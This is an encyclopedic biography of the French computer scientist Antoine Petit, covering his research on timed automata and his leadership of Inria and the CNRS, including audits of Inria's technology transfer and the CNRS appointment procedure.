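# Antoine Petit: computer scientist, head of Inria and president of the CNRS

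## His training, his early posts and the institutions he worked in

Antoine Petit is a French computer scientist, born on 18 June 1960 in Levallois-Perret, just outside Paris. His research was in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a model of a system meets its specification. From the early 2000s he moved into research management. He later headed Inria, the national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics, and then the CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, which covers every discipline. His second term at the CNRS ended on 8 February 2026, and on 10 June President Emmanuel Macron named the physicist Thierry Dauxois to succeed him (CNRS, 2026).

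| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1984–1989 | Assistant, Université d'Orléans |
| 1989–1994 | Lecturer, Université Paris-Sud (1991–1993 on secondment to the CNRS) |
| 1994–2003 | Professor, ENS Cachan; head of the computer science department 1995–2001 |
| 2001–2003 | Deputy director in the research ministry, alongside his chair |
| 2004–2006 | CNRS: scientific director, then director for the south-west |
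| 2006–2014 | Inria: head of the Paris-Rocquencourt centre, then deputy CEO from 2010 |
| 2014–2018 | Chairman and CEO of Inria |
| 2018–2026 | Chairman and CEO of the CNRS |

"Chairman and CEO" translates *président-directeur général* (PDG), the French title for the single head of Inria or the CNRS. "President" of the CNRS refers to the same post.

### From mathematics to computer science

Petit first studied mathematics, taking a master's degree at Paris-Sud in 1981, according to *Antoine Petit*, a profile published by the Berlin science conference Falling Walls. He passed the CAPES, the ordinary certificate for secondary-school teachers, the same year and the agrégation in 1982. *Notice détaillée et travaux* (Petit, 2014), the long CV he wrote shortly before he became head of Inria, lists both qualifications.

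The agrégation is a competition for teaching posts, not a degree. The state fixes the number of places each year. Candidates sit long written papers, and those who pass give lessons and answer questions before a jury, which awards the places to the highest-ranked. Winners get a permanent teaching post, in principle in a lycée, but many French mathematicians sit the examination on their way into research, and universities hire winners too. Petit later worked for the jury. In 1997 and 1998 he marked the written paper in mathematics for computer science and examined candidates orally, and in 1998 he also set the paper. *Antoine Petit New Chairman and CEO of Inria*, a notice in ERCIM News, the newsletter of a European computing consortium, introduces him as "Associate Professor of Mathematics", which looks like a mistranslation of *agrégé de mathématiques*.

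Petit defended his doctoral thesis in computer science, *Déterminisme et non-générateurs* ("Determinism and non-generators"), at Université Paris 7, later Paris Diderot, on 25 June 1985. Luc Boasson supervised it. It was a *thèse de troisième cycle*, the shorter of the two doctorates in the older French system, though English-language biographies call it a PhD.

The thesis is in formal language theory, where a language is a set of strings of symbols. A context-free language is one that a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack for its memory, can recognise. The language is deterministic if some such machine can recognise it with at most one possible move at each step. A generator is a context-free language from which finite-state devices can produce every other context-free language by rewriting its strings. For example, the language of correctly nested round and square brackets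 is a generator. The language with only one kind of bracket is not, because a machine can check the nesting by counting how many brackets are open, and a count does not record the order in which different kinds of bracket were opened. Boasson and Petit presented work on deterministic languages and non-generators in 1985 at STACS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and published a journal article on the subject in 1987.

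### Orléans, Paris-Sud and Cachan

By then he was already working at Orléans, which he had joined in 1984 as an *assistant-agrégé*, a junior university post for people who hold the agrégation. In 1989 he moved to Paris-Sud as *maître de conférences*, the first permanent grade for a university teacher who also does research.

The CNRS first employed Petit in 1991, when he went on secondment to the Laboratoire de recherche en informatique (LRI) as a *chargé de recherche*, a full-time researcher. Secondment lets French civil servants work temporarily for another public body while keeping their original post, and Petit returned to his lectureship in 1993. He stayed at the same university throughout, because the LRI belonged to both the CNRS and Paris-Sud. In February 1993 he obtained his habilitation, the qualification to supervise doctoral theses, at Paris-Sud. The jury included Antoni Mazurkiewicz,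 a Polish computer scientist whose theory of traces, a way of describing parallel computations, was the subject of many of Petit's papers in those years.

In autumn 1994 he became a professor at the École normale supérieure de Cachan, now ENS Paris-Saclay. The écoles normales supérieures are grandes écoles, selective institutions that admit students by competitive examination, and they prepare students mainly for teaching and research. Petit's CV lists only university degrees and no studies at Cachan. He ran the school's computer science department from autumn 1995 to October 2001. He helped to create a joint programme in mathematics and computer science with Paris 7 in 1997, and in 2000 he proposed a plan to the school's management to develop computer science as a teaching subject. A second joint programme followed in 2002, with options in bioinformatics, scientific computing and security,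 and in 2003 the school opened a new entrance competition in computer science to supply it with students. Outside Cachan, he initiated the thesis prize that SPECIF, a French association of academic computer scientists, founded in 1998 and that is now named after Gilles Kahn.

Petit worked part-time in administration before he had a chair. According to his CV, he spent about half his working time at the research ministry from December 1993 to October 1996, as an adviser on computer science in its scientific and technical mission. The usual account has him turning to administration after about twenty years as an ordinary academic. The biography that the CNRS (2022) issued at the start of his second term dates his arrival at the ministry to November 2001, and he gave members of parliament much the same picture in 2018. His earlier ministry work makes the full-time posts of the 2000s less of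 a break than the short biographies suggest.

### How France divides its public research

These early moves took Petit across the main divide in French public research, which separates the universities and grandes écoles from national research bodies such as the CNRS, Inria and Inserm, the institute for health research. Academics at the universities and grandes écoles are teacher-researchers (*enseignants-chercheurs*), who must both teach and do research. The national bodies employ full-time researchers, who are civil servants with permanent posts and have no obligation to teach. A decree of 30 December 1983 governs their status. An Assemblée nationale text on research careers describes entry by competition even at the senior grade of research director first class, where a small share of places may go to outsiders with at least twelve years in research or equivalent work.

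Funding agencies make up the remaining part. The main French one, the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), runs no laboratories. It awards grants lasting a few years to projects selected by competition, and people from a university and a national body can apply together. A single team may include a lecturer paid by the university, a researcher paid by the CNRS and a doctoral student on an ANR grant. At the hearing on his first nomination to the CNRS, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 22* (2018), Petit accepted the phrase "mikado institutionnel" for this arrangement. Mikado is a game of pick-up sticks in which it is hard to lift one stick without disturbing the rest. He told the deputies that there was no choice but to work with the arrangement. He also wanted the priorities of the CNRS and the agencies to fit together better.

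The CNRS, founded in 1939, is by far the broadest of the national bodies, and its home page describes it as the only French organisation active in all scientific fields. It has nearly 35,000 staff, an annual budget of €4 billion and more than 1,000 research units, according to Maxime Michelet, the deputy who reported on Dauxois's nomination (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 84*, 2026). Ten institutes, each responsible for a broad discipline, oversee the units. The number of institutes may soon fall, since Dauxois told the deputies he wanted seven, and Clavey (2026) reported in *Maths, informatique et astronomie* in September that he was pressing for the reduction.

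More than 800 of these units are joint research units (*unités mixtes de recherche*, or UMR), laboratories that the CNRS runs with a university, a grande école or another partner. Each partner contributes its own staff and resources, and a single director manages the laboratory. According to Petit's CV, the south-western region that he directed for the CNRS in 2004 and 2005 had about 180 laboratories with some 9,500 permanent staff, of whom the CNRS employed fewer than 4,000. He put quotation marks around the "of" in laboratories "of" the CNRS because nearly all of them also belong to another institution, and he argued that the partners in a laboratory should coordinate their policies.

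The system spreads the CNRS across the whole country, but running it takes time. Michelet cited a finding by the Cour des comptes, the state audit court, that administrative work takes 20 to 30% of researchers' time on average and up to 80% of a unit director's. He granted that other institutions have the same problem, but blamed it partly on the CNRS's structure. Units also vary widely in size. The institute for nuclear and particle physics has 19 units for 1,699 permanent staff, about 89 each, while the institute for the humanities and social sciences has 279 units for 3,007 permanent CNRS staff, about 11 each. In 2023 the national evaluation agency, Hcéres, recommended that the CNRS continue to reduce the number of joint units and favour strong, visible ones. A low average doesn't necessarily mean waste, however, because a humanities unit with 11 CNRS staff may have many more colleagues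 on the university's payroll.

Inria has a narrower scope than the CNRS and organises its research in smaller units. Its basic unit is the project team (*équipe-projet*), a small group formed around one research topic for a limited time, whereas a joint research unit is large and lasting and, in computer science at least, is meant to bring together all the specialists at a site. According to Petit's figures, the Paris-Rocquencourt centre, which he headed from 2006 to 2010, had almost 600 people in about forty project teams and nine support services, so a team had fifteen members or fewer on average. His figures for the CNRS department for information science and technology in 2004 are about 110 laboratories and nearly 11,500 people, or roughly a hundred per laboratory.

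Inria and the CNRS overlap. The CNRS has its own institute for computer science, and by 2014 Inria shared more than 80% of its project teams with at least one other institution. About 1,750 researchers and teacher-researchers in those teams were paid mainly by other institutions. A computer scientist can belong to both a CNRS joint unit and an Inria project team while being paid by a university. As a result, the head of either body can make few decisions about a laboratory alone.

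### How the president of the CNRS gets the job

According to *Antoine Petit, Chairman and CEO*, a CNRS web page from his time in office, the holder of the post defines the organisation's policy within a strategy agreed by the board of directors, manages its science, administration and finances, and leads its dealings with universities and business. A decree in the Council of Ministers appoints the holder for a four-year term.

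The President of the Republic makes the appointment, but Parliament has a limited veto. The *Loi constitutionnelle n° 2008-724* (2008) introduced this veto by adding a paragraph to Article 13 of the *Constitution* (Assemblée nationale edition). For certain posts important to rights and freedoms or to the nation's economic and social life, the president must first obtain a public opinion from one standing committee in each chamber. He cannot make the appointment if at least three fifths of the combined votes cast in the two committees are against it. In the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du 29 septembre 2009* (2009), a speaker defending the implementing bills said the procedure would establish nominees' competence and guarantee their independence from the executive.

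The call for applications to succeed Petit was due to close on 5 January 2026, before his term ended, but the deadline was moved to 20 February, after it had ended. On 21 May the French president announced that he had chosen Dauxois. The Senate's culture committee heard Dauxois on 2 June, and the National Assembly's committee for cultural affairs and education heard him on 3 June. Members of both committees voted by secret ballot, and the votes were counted late that morning, after the second hearing.

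An example with invented numbers shows how the three-fifths rule works:

| Invented vote | Against | For | Blank | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Assembly committee | 30 | 15 | 5 | 45 |
| Senate committee | 15 | 20 | 0 | 35 |
| Both together | 45 | 35 | 5 | 80 |

Blocking the appointment in the invented case takes 48 votes, three fifths of the 80 cast. Only 45 were against, so the president may go ahead, although most of those who expressed a view opposed the nominee and the Assembly's committee rejected him by two to one. If three supporters in either committee had switched sides, the total against would have reached 48 and blocked the appointment. Blank ballots do not count as votes cast. Even if all five members who voted blank had voted against, the opposition would have had 50 of 85 votes, one short of the 51 needed. In the real ballot on Dauxois, 24 members of the Assembly's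 committee took part, three of them left their ballots blank, spoiled them or abstained, and the Assemblée nationale recorded 21 votes cast, all in favour.

The threshold makes a veto hard to obtain, because opponents need a large majority across two chambers that often have different political majorities. Deputies of the Nouvelle Gauche group (the Socialists and their allies) once proposed reversing the rule, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, so that a nominee would need three fifths of the votes in favour. The hypothetical candidate above, with 35 votes out of 80, would have fallen 13 short.

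## Research on verifying real-time systems

Petit's field is formal verification, in which a proof covers every possible run of the model, while testing covers only the runs that someone has tried. In model checking, a program goes through all the states that the model can reach and, if one of them breaks the specification, returns a sequence of steps leading to it.

According to ERCIM News, Petit specialises in methods based on transition systems for parallel and real-time systems. He worked on parallel systems first, and part of that work, with Paul Gastin, was on infinite traces. In Mazurkiewicz's theory of traces, some pairs of actions are independent, for example because they take place on different machines, and two sequences that differ only in the order of independent actions count as the same trace. Infinite traces describe systems that should never stop, such as operating systems.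 If one machine performs *a* forever and another performs *b* once, then *baaa…*, *abaaa…* and *aabaaa…* are all the same trace. However, traces don't include how long actions take, and the correctness of a real-time system depends partly on timing.

### Timed automata

Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, give airplanes and toasters as examples of systems whose controllers depend on timing. Their timed automaton is a finite-state machine with a finite number of clocks, which all start at zero and run at the same speed. Each transition between states has a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the transition occurs, and may reset some clocks to zero. Transitions take no time. The automaton accepts timed words, which are sequences of events with the time of each.

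Lecture slides from TalTech, the Tallinn University of Technology, use the example of a lamp with one button and one clock, x. The lamp is off, light or bright. Pressing the button when the lamp is off switches it to light and resets x to zero. A second press switches it to bright if x ≤ 3 and off if x > 3. Someone who waits 4.32 time units, presses, waits 2.51 and presses again gets the bright light, because x is 2.51 at the second press. In a second version, the lamp also turns itself off after 100 time units. The clock may not exceed 100 while the lamp is on, and a transition with the guard x = 100 leads back to off.

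The basic question about such a model is reachability, meaning whether any run leads to a given state, such as an unsafe one. Clocks take real values, so even the lamp has infinitely many situations, and they can't be checked one by one. Alur and Dill showed that checking finitely many groups of clock values, called regions, is enough. A guard compares a clock with whole numbers (fractions can be rescaled), so it cannot distinguish 2.51 from 2.6, and once a clock has passed the largest constant in the guards, its exact value no longer matters. In the second lamp that constant is 100, which gives 202 regions: the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, the 100 gaps between them, and everything above 100.

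With two or more clocks, a region also has to fix the order of their fractional parts, which determines which clock reaches a whole number next. If x = 1.3 and y = 0.6, y reaches 1 while x is still below 2. If x = 1.6 and y = 0.3, x reaches 2 first. Both pairs have x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, but only the first can go on to satisfy the guard "y = 1 and x < 2", so they belong to different regions.

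All the clock values in one region allow the same sequences of transitions, so one can instead search an ordinary finite automaton in which each state combines a state of the original with a region. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks, but the search does not have to store them all. Reachability is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be decided with a polynomial amount of memory and is as hard as any other problem that can. Some other questions about timed automata are undecidable. For example, Alur and Dill proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every timed automaton, whether it accepts all timed words.

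### Silent transitions

Petit worked on timed automata at the Laboratoire Spécification et Vérification (LSV), the verification laboratory at ENS Cachan, where he held his chair. His address on a 1997 paper was the LSV. The laboratory was at first an associated unit of the CNRS and by 2000 a joint research unit. Petit and other members of the laboratory wrote *Systems and Software Verification*, a textbook on model checking. His main results on timed automata are all joint work. He obtained those on silent transitions with Béatrice Bérard, also at the LSV, Volker Diekert in Stuttgart, and Gastin, then at Université Paris 7.

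A silent transition is a move that an outside observer cannot see, such as a message between two components of the same system. One can always eliminate silent transitions from an ordinary finite automaton without changing what it accepts. Alur and Dill included them in their first paper on timed automata in 1990, but most later work left them out. Bérard, Petit and colleagues (1998) combined two conference papers on the effect of this omission and showed that timed automata with silent transitions accept some timed languages that no timed automaton accepts without them.

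A simple case is the language with one event, *a*, which may occur only at even times. Bouyer, Haddad and Reynier, in *Undecidability Results for Timed Automata with Silent Transitions*, give an automaton for it with one state and one clock, x. Event *a* can occur only when x = 0. A silent loop, which can be taken only when x = 2, resets x to 0. As long as the automaton takes the loop every 2 units, x is 0 at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, and *a* can occur only then. If it misses the loop once, x runs past 2 and neither *a* nor the loop can occur again.

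Suppose that an automaton without silent transitions accepted the same language, and that the largest constant in its guards was 10. It would have to accept a word whose first event comes at time 12. No transition has reset a clock before then, so every clock reads 12. At time 13 every clock would read 13, which is also above 10, so every guard that held at time 12 would still hold. The automaton would therefore also accept an *a* at time 13, an odd number. The same argument works for any larger constant, with a later even time in place of 12.

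In this example, the silent loop may have to run many times in a row before anything visible happens. In *Removing ε-Transitions in Timed Automata*, Diekert, Gastin and Petit found a language that needs silent transitions even though its automaton never takes two in a row. In each unit of time, either *b* occurs once inside the unit or *a* occurs exactly at its end. If *b* occurs, a silent transition resets the clock at the end of the unit.

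To prove that nothing visible can replace this reset, they introduced the notion of a precise time. A time is precise for a path through the automaton if some step on the path can happen only then. They proved that, without silent transitions, every precise time after zero follows another precise time by no more than the largest constant in the guards. Suppose *b* occurs in every unit for longer than that constant, at moments that no combination of the constants produces, and *a* occurs afterwards. The time of the *a* is precise, since *a* can come only at the end of a unit, but no *b* before it has a precise time. The automaton therefore has no exact moment to measure from and cannot require *a* to come at the end of a unit.

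The same group also worked out when silent transitions can be removed. Those that reset no clock can always be removed by moving their guards to a neighbouring visible transition. Those that do reset a clock can be removed if none of them lies on a cycle, a path that leads back to its starting state. The construction replaces the reset clock's unknown value with a lower and an upper bound. Two extra clocks track these bounds, and each later guard narrows the range between them.

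This second removal works only if one excludes Zeno words, in which infinitely many events occur in a bounded time. In the counterexample, a silent transition resets the clock x at some moment before the first *a*, and all later *a*'s must come while x < 1. Suppose the *a*'s come at 5, 5.5, 5.75, 5.875 and so on, approaching 6. The reset comes before time 5, so x reaches 1 before time 6, infinitely many *a*'s come too late, and the original automaton rejects the word. But any finite number of these events would be acceptable if the reset came late enough, and the new automaton checks its bounds one event at a time, so it accepts the whole word. Diekert and colleagues proved that no automaton without silent transitions recognizes this language. They also found that removal can make an automaton far larger, and therefore argued for keeping silent transitions as a compact notation.

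The condition about cycles is sufficient but not necessary, so some automata that fail it still have an equivalent without silent transitions. Bouyer, Haddad and Reynier proved that no algorithm can recognise all automata that have such an equivalent. Their proof reuses the even-times language, starting from any timed automaton without silent transitions, with language L, and adding a new event *c*. The new automaton accepts a word with one *c* if the part before *c* belongs to L, or if the events after *c* all come at even distances from it. If L contains every timed word, the first condition always holds and the new automaton needs no silent transitions. If L lacks a word, that word can come before *c*, and the automaton then needs a silent loop to check for even times. An algorithm that recognised removable silent transitions would therefore also decide whether L contains every timed word,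 which Alur and Dill had shown to be undecidable.

Later papers changed the problem. *Removing all silent transitions from timed automata*, co-written by Ruggero Lanotte, allows periodic guards and updates, which make it possible to remove every silent transition. For example, a guard that tests whether a clock is even can handle the even-times language without silent transitions. In *Bounded Determinization of Timed Automata with Silent Transitions*, Lorber, Rosenmann and colleagues (2015) instead limit the number of visible events. Their procedure unfolds the automaton into a finite tree and removes the silent transitions one by one. They designed it for generating tests, where runs are finite anyway. Rosenmann (2014), in *The Timestamp of Timed Automata*, keeps silent transitions and computes all the times at which each visible event can occur. If these times continue indefinitely, they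 eventually follow a periodic pattern.

### Updatable timed automata

In a classical timed automaton, a transition can change a clock only by resetting it to zero. *Are Timed Automata Updatable?* considers other changes, such as setting a clock to 5, copying another clock or adding 1. Petit wrote it with Patricia Bouyer, Catherine Dufourd and Emmanuel Fleury, and all four were at the LSV when they began this work in 2000. A companion paper, *Expressiveness of Updatable Timed Automata*, followed the same line of work, and the full journal version, *Updatable Timed Automata*, came out in 2004. By then Petit had left his chair for research management, and Bouyer, Gastin and others took the subject further without him.

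Reachability is undecidable for updatable timed automata in general, even when the only updates allowed are resets and x := x − 1. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose two counters hold non-negative whole numbers. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter, or subtracts 1 if the counter is above zero and otherwise jumps to another instruction. Marvin Minsky proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts.

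An automaton with clocks x, y and z can imitate the machine. The values of x and y are the counters, and z controls the passage of time. Each step begins with z = 0, and a guard z = 0 forces the automaton to act before any time passes. To subtract 1 from x, it checks that x ≥ 1 and applies x := x − 1. Adding 1 is harder, because a clock goes up only if the automaton waits, and then all the clocks go up. The automaton waits until z = 1, resets z, and subtracts 1 from y:

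| Step | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Wait until z = 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Reset z | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| y := y − 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

At the end, x is one higher and y has its original value. Translating every instruction this way makes the automaton reach its final state if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide halting.

The update x := x + 1 disrupts the regions less than x := x − 1 does, although it looks just as powerful. Suppose the largest constant for x is 3, so that all values above 3 form one region. Adding 1 to 3.5 or 10 gives a value in the same region, but subtracting 1 gives 2.5 and 9, which lie in different regions. A larger constant doesn't help, because the same thing happens just above it. For an update x := y + c, Bouyer and colleagues require the constant for x to be no larger than the constant for y plus c. No constant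 can meet this condition for x := x − 1, because it would have to be no larger than itself minus 1.

Addition is safe only if every guard compares a clock with a constant rather than with another clock. If a guard may compare two clocks, the automaton can use addition to subtract. Suppose x reads 4. While z stays at 0, the automaton resets a fourth clock, w, and adds 1 to it any number of times. The guard x − w = 1 lets the run continue only if w has reached 3. The automaton then resets x and adds 1 to it until x = w. Now x reads 3, and the automaton can simulate the two-counter machine as before. Bouyer and colleagues called this dependence on the guards surprising, because in the classical model one can always rewrite an automaton as an equivalent one without guards that compare two clocks.

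Their results for some of the main updates, each in combination with resets, are as follows:

| Update | Guards compare clocks with constants only | Guards may also compare two clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Set x to a constant, or to the value of y | Decidable | Decidable |
| x := x + 1 | Decidable | Undecidable |
| x := x − 1 | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Set x to any value below a constant | Decidable | Decidable |
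| Set x to any value above a constant | Decidable | Undecidable |

The decidable cases are all PSPACE-complete, like reachability in the classical model. They are also no more expressive than timed automata with silent transitions, because any updatable automaton from a decidable class can be converted into such an automaton. For instance, an update that sets x to an arbitrary value below 1 becomes a silent transition at an arbitrary moment in the next unit of time. Some conversions need silent transitions. For example, an updatable automaton can accept the language of *a*'s and *b*'s from the 1997 paper with visible transitions alone, but a classical one cannot. Conversion usually makes the automaton exponentially larger, so the main advantage of updates is that they keep models short.

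Software has to analyse the short model directly to benefit from this. Verification tools such as UPPAAL work with zones, which are sets of clock values described by inequalities such as x − y ≤ 5 and are larger than regions. As of 2020, the zone methods in these tools covered only updates that set a clock to a constant. In *Reachability for updatable timed automata made faster and more effective*, Gastin, Mukherjee and Srivathsan (2020) improved a method for more general updates. The method first finds which inequalities can matter from each state onwards, and the search then skips any zone that an earlier one already covers.

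The new analysis collects fewer inequalities than the previous one and finishes on more automata, including those with bounded subtraction, which allow x := x − c only where x cannot exceed a known limit. The limit prevents these automata from simulating a two-counter machine, whose counters can grow forever, so reachability becomes decidable again. Researchers use these automata to model schedulers that interrupt one task to run another. Gastin, by then at the LSV himself, and his co-authors built the analysis into the open-source tool TChecker. In their experiments, it was faster than the previous analysis whenever both produced a result.

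## From the research ministry to the head of Inria, 2001 to 2018

In June 2001 Petit took a half-time post as adviser to the CNRS department for information and communication science and technology. According to his CV, he became deputy director in the research ministry's research directorate that November, responsible for mathematics and computing. Falling Walls dates this appointment to 2002, and Petit often counted his management career from that year.

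The ministry post took 80% of his working time, and he kept a third of his teaching at Cachan. He and three or four other scientists supervised what the CNRS and Inria did in his fields and dealt with national mathematics institutions such as the Institut Henri Poincaré. He also worked on how the ministry spent its research fund. In 2003 the ministry started three grant programmes, on links between mathematics and other fields (€1 million), large data sets (€5.5 million) and computer security (€5.5 million). All three later led to programmes at the ANR.

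At the start of 2004 Petit went to the CNRS on secondment, as scientific director of the department he had advised. More than half of the people in its laboratories, about 6,500, had permanent posts. He persuaded the CNRS management to give computing extra staff rather than extra money, because he thought the laboratories needed "arms" more than funds. The department favoured large laboratories and was strict about recognising new ones. It also surveyed every unit's publications, patents, new companies and doctorates, and used the results when setting budgets.

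In September 2004 he moved to the South-West directorate, one of five inter-regional directorates that Bernard Larrouturou, then director general of the CNRS, had just created. Petit had a team of about ten and negotiated with universities, regional councils and companies, while the scientific departments in Paris kept their role in the laboratories. The job ended abruptly in January 2006, after Larrouturou's "resignation" (the quotation marks are in the CV). Petit went back to Cachan for six months and finished several studies of timed automata with Bérard and Gastin. He describes this as his only real research since 2004.

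### Rising through Inria

Petit joined Inria in 2006 as head of the Paris-Rocquencourt centre. ERCIM News dates this to July, the CNRS to August, and his own CV gives both months. Like other Inria centres, it was both a large laboratory and a local branch of the institute's administration, and it had a yearly budget of about €35 million. Petit's main change was to open it to universities and grandes écoles. The share of its project teams with an outside partner rose from a quarter in 2004 to more than half by 2010, although the number of teams hardly changed. He also opened a site inside Paris and simplified procedures that had not kept up with Inria's growth.

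Petit continued to advise the CNRS, and in 2009 he chaired a working group on how it should organise computing. The group's report contributed to the creation of the CNRS institute for computer science later that year. From March to September 2010 he was interim director of Inria's Saclay centre.

He became deputy CEO in August or September 2010 (the CV again gives both). He coordinated the directors of the research centres and supervised relations with ministries, universities, companies and local authorities. He was also interim head of administration for seven months in 2012 and 2013, and interim head of technology transfer (getting research results into use in companies) for six months in 2013. He had a large part in writing Inria's contract with the state for 2011 to 2014. Under that contract, Inria met its target for income from company contracts but produced only 16 of the 35 start-ups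 planned.

ERCIM News dates his five-year appointment as chairman and CEO to 26 September 2014, while the CNRS dates it to October. Both dates could be right if he took up the post a few days after his appointment.

### Excellence in the service of transfer

Petit summed up his strategy in a slogan, "scientific excellence serving technology transfer and society". He told deputies at an Assemblée nationale hearing in January 2018 that excellence was the basis of everything else. Technology transfer had been one of Inria's tasks since its foundation in 1967, but Petit's strategy made it one of the purposes of the research. Inria also gained a deputy head for transfer, alongside one for science and one for administration.

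Two outside assessments cover his time in charge. *Audit de l'Institut national de recherche en informatique et en automatique (INRIA)* (Lartail, Kallenbach and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of an audit of Inria's work with companies, which the ministers for the economy and for research ordered in September 2016. Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2019) covers all of Inria's activities from 2013 to 2017.

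Lartail and colleagues give figures for several targets in the contract with the state for 2015 to 2019:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten start-ups a year on average | Ten reached in both 2015 and 2016 |
| Income from company contracts up 40% by 2019 | €5.2 million in 2014 and 2015, €5.8 million in 2016 |
| Five new "Innovation Labs" a year, each joining a project team and a smaller company | About two a year since 2010 |
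| 130 joint projects with industry under French grant schemes | 169 in 2014, 131 in 2015 |
| Success rate for European Research Council grants at least 20% above the European average | 15.0% against 11.4% in 2014, 20.0% against 12.7% in 2015 |

Hcéres concluded that Inria had met nearly all its objectives, whereas Lartail and colleagues called the figures on transfer disappointing. The difference is partly due to how one reads the targets. The aim was to keep the number of joint projects steady at a starting level first estimated at 130, which Inria later corrected to 169. The 131 projects in 2015 therefore just met the target as written, but that was 22% fewer than the year before.

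The audit is the stronger source on transfer. The auditors visited all eight centres and compared Inria with similar institutes, while the Hcéres committee relied mainly on Inria's self-evaluation, supplemented by interviews. Michel Cosnard, Petit's predecessor at Inria, countersigned the Hcéres evaluation as the agency's president, although a separate committee of experts carried it out.

### Foreign recruits, start-ups and industrial partners

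As evidence that the strategy had worked, Petit told the deputies that more than half of the researchers Inria recruited each year were not French and that its project teams included nearly a hundred nationalities. He cited no source for either figure. He also claimed exceptional results at the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers through open competition. This claim is better supported, since Hcéres counted 42 grants to Inria in computer science, more than to any other institution in Europe. Hcéres nevertheless advised Inria to change researchers' terms of employment to attract more people, and noted that the newer centres in Lille and Bordeaux had trouble growing.

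He was right that the number of start-ups created each year had doubled. Inria produced 24 in the five years before the 2015 contract, or about five a year, and ten in both 2015 and 2016. According to Inria's *NETVA 2016* (2016), five of the 23 young companies that the foreign ministry chose that year for a programme on entering the North American market came from the institute.

The number of companies created is a poor measure of their economic value. Of the 142 companies Inria had counted since 1977, 72 were still active. Among those founded between 1998 and 2007, 76% survived for five years, compared with 85% of innovative French companies in general. Lartail and colleagues thought ten new companies a year was a modest target in such a lively sector, and suggested also counting the jobs the companies had created after five years. They acknowledged that Inria's start-ups were always rich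 in technology, whereas most new digital companies sold commercial services on the web.

Petit also spoke of new strategic partnerships with Fujitsu, Samsung, Facebook, Orange and Safran. A list that Inria gave the auditors in May 2017 includes all but Safran, which may have signed later. According to Hcéres, Inria had very long-standing relations with Orange, though the agreement itself may have been new.

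Research contracts with companies brought in only about 2.5% of Inria's budget in 2016. This income had grown by 11% since 2014, well short of the 40% planned by 2019. Lartail and colleagues compared Inria with seven other Carnot institutes, public research bodies that hold a state label for work with companies, and found that it earned the least from contracts. About a tenth of the project teams brought in more than half of this income. Of some 230 companies that had contracts with Inria between 2012 and 2016, only 18 signed three or more. Nearly a third of those 18 were foreign, so the auditors asked how large a role France wanted foreign companies to play in its public research.

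In answer to that last point, Petit told the deputies that foreign companies were often more used to working with academics than French ones were, and easier to work with. He added that there were exceptions and that French companies were changing.

Petit also thought the state should care that a shared laboratory had won a contract, not which partner handled the money. If the state judges each institution by the contracts it manages, the CNRS, a university and a grande école that share a laboratory will fight over who manages a large industrial contract it wins. Most of Inria's project teams are shared, and some of their contracts appear only in its partners' accounts, so Inria's own figures understate them. Lartail and colleagues accepted this explanation in part. They also noted that the managements of Inria and the CNRS had held no joint committee on transfer since 2015.

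### Criticism of the management

The auditors' sharpest complaint was about Inria's data. Income from company contracts had grown by between 11% and 44%, depending on which of Inria's figures they used. They never received some documents, despite reminders, and wrote that senior management's distance from the audit had not helped. They also blamed the supervising ministries, which sat on Inria's board but did not question the results.

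Lartail and colleagues also found that the strategy had had little effect on researchers' careers. Promotion depended mainly on scientific excellence, and work with companies could slow a researcher's publications, so researchers had a reason to avoid such work even while management encouraged it. Lartail and colleagues recommended taking transfer into account in promotions and in project teams' budgets.

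Inria's management and the auditors also disagreed over how much money Inria should earn for itself. The management wanted to keep this income between 20% and 25% of the total, so that outside funders would not steer the research. The auditors replied that Inserm earned more than 30% without losing control of its scientific policy. They added that Inria might exceed its own ceiling if it earned 40% more from companies and kept up its grant-funded projects.

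Some partners were also dissatisfied. SystemX near Paris and B<>com in Rennes are technological research institutes where public and company researchers work side by side. Their leaders valued Inria's participation but told the auditors that Inria made small commitments and did not always keep them. Inria objected that having to work on the institutes' premises cut its researchers off from their own teams, and it disliked the intellectual property terms. Petit knew SystemX well, having joined its board and become its treasurer in 2012.

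Petit had left Inria by the time the audit came out in March 2018. According to Science|Business' *Antoine Petit named Chairman and CEO of the CNRS*, President Macron had appointed him to the CNRS on 24 January. His term at Inria was due to end about twenty months later. François Sillion, by then head of Inria, signed the institute's response to the audit.

### Software Heritage and TransAlgo

Petit gave the deputies two examples of the "society" part of his slogan, Software Heritage and TransAlgo. Both fit a task that the government had enlarged shortly before he took over Inria. Until July 2014, that task under Inria's founding decree was only to carry out scientific assessments. Under the revised decree, it is to support public policy on the social, educational and industrial problems of digital technology.

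Software Heritage is an archive of source code, the text that programmers write and computers translate or execute. The code of free software is open to everyone, but it is scattered over many websites, and a program can disappear when its site closes. The project collects and indexes this code. Students can learn from other programmers' mistakes, researchers can build tools that detect faults, and developers can find components to reuse.

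The archive was among the projects in Inria's 2015–2019 contract, and Inria launched it publicly in 2016 after an internal trial. Microsoft and DANS, a Dutch data archive, were the first international partners. Intel, Huawei, Nokia Bell Labs, Société Générale and the University of Bologna followed, and Inria signed an agreement with UNESCO in April 2017. Lartail and colleagues, who criticized much else in their audit, expected the project to have a large effect on society. The archive held almost four billion source files by then. Petit's role was to back and promote the project as head of the institute, and he liked to call it the "library of Alexandria" of software.

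TransAlgo is a platform on the transparency of algorithms, meaning whether people can find out what data and criteria a program uses, for example to rank search results or applicants. Petit presented it to the deputies as part of Inria's work providing advice and expertise, in which he said the institute had invested heavily.

### Artificial intelligence

Inria published a white paper on AI in 2016, and in 2017 it took part in France IA, a government exercise to prepare a national strategy. After Petit had left, four projects were chosen to become national AI institutes, and Hcéres later praised Inria's role in three of them.

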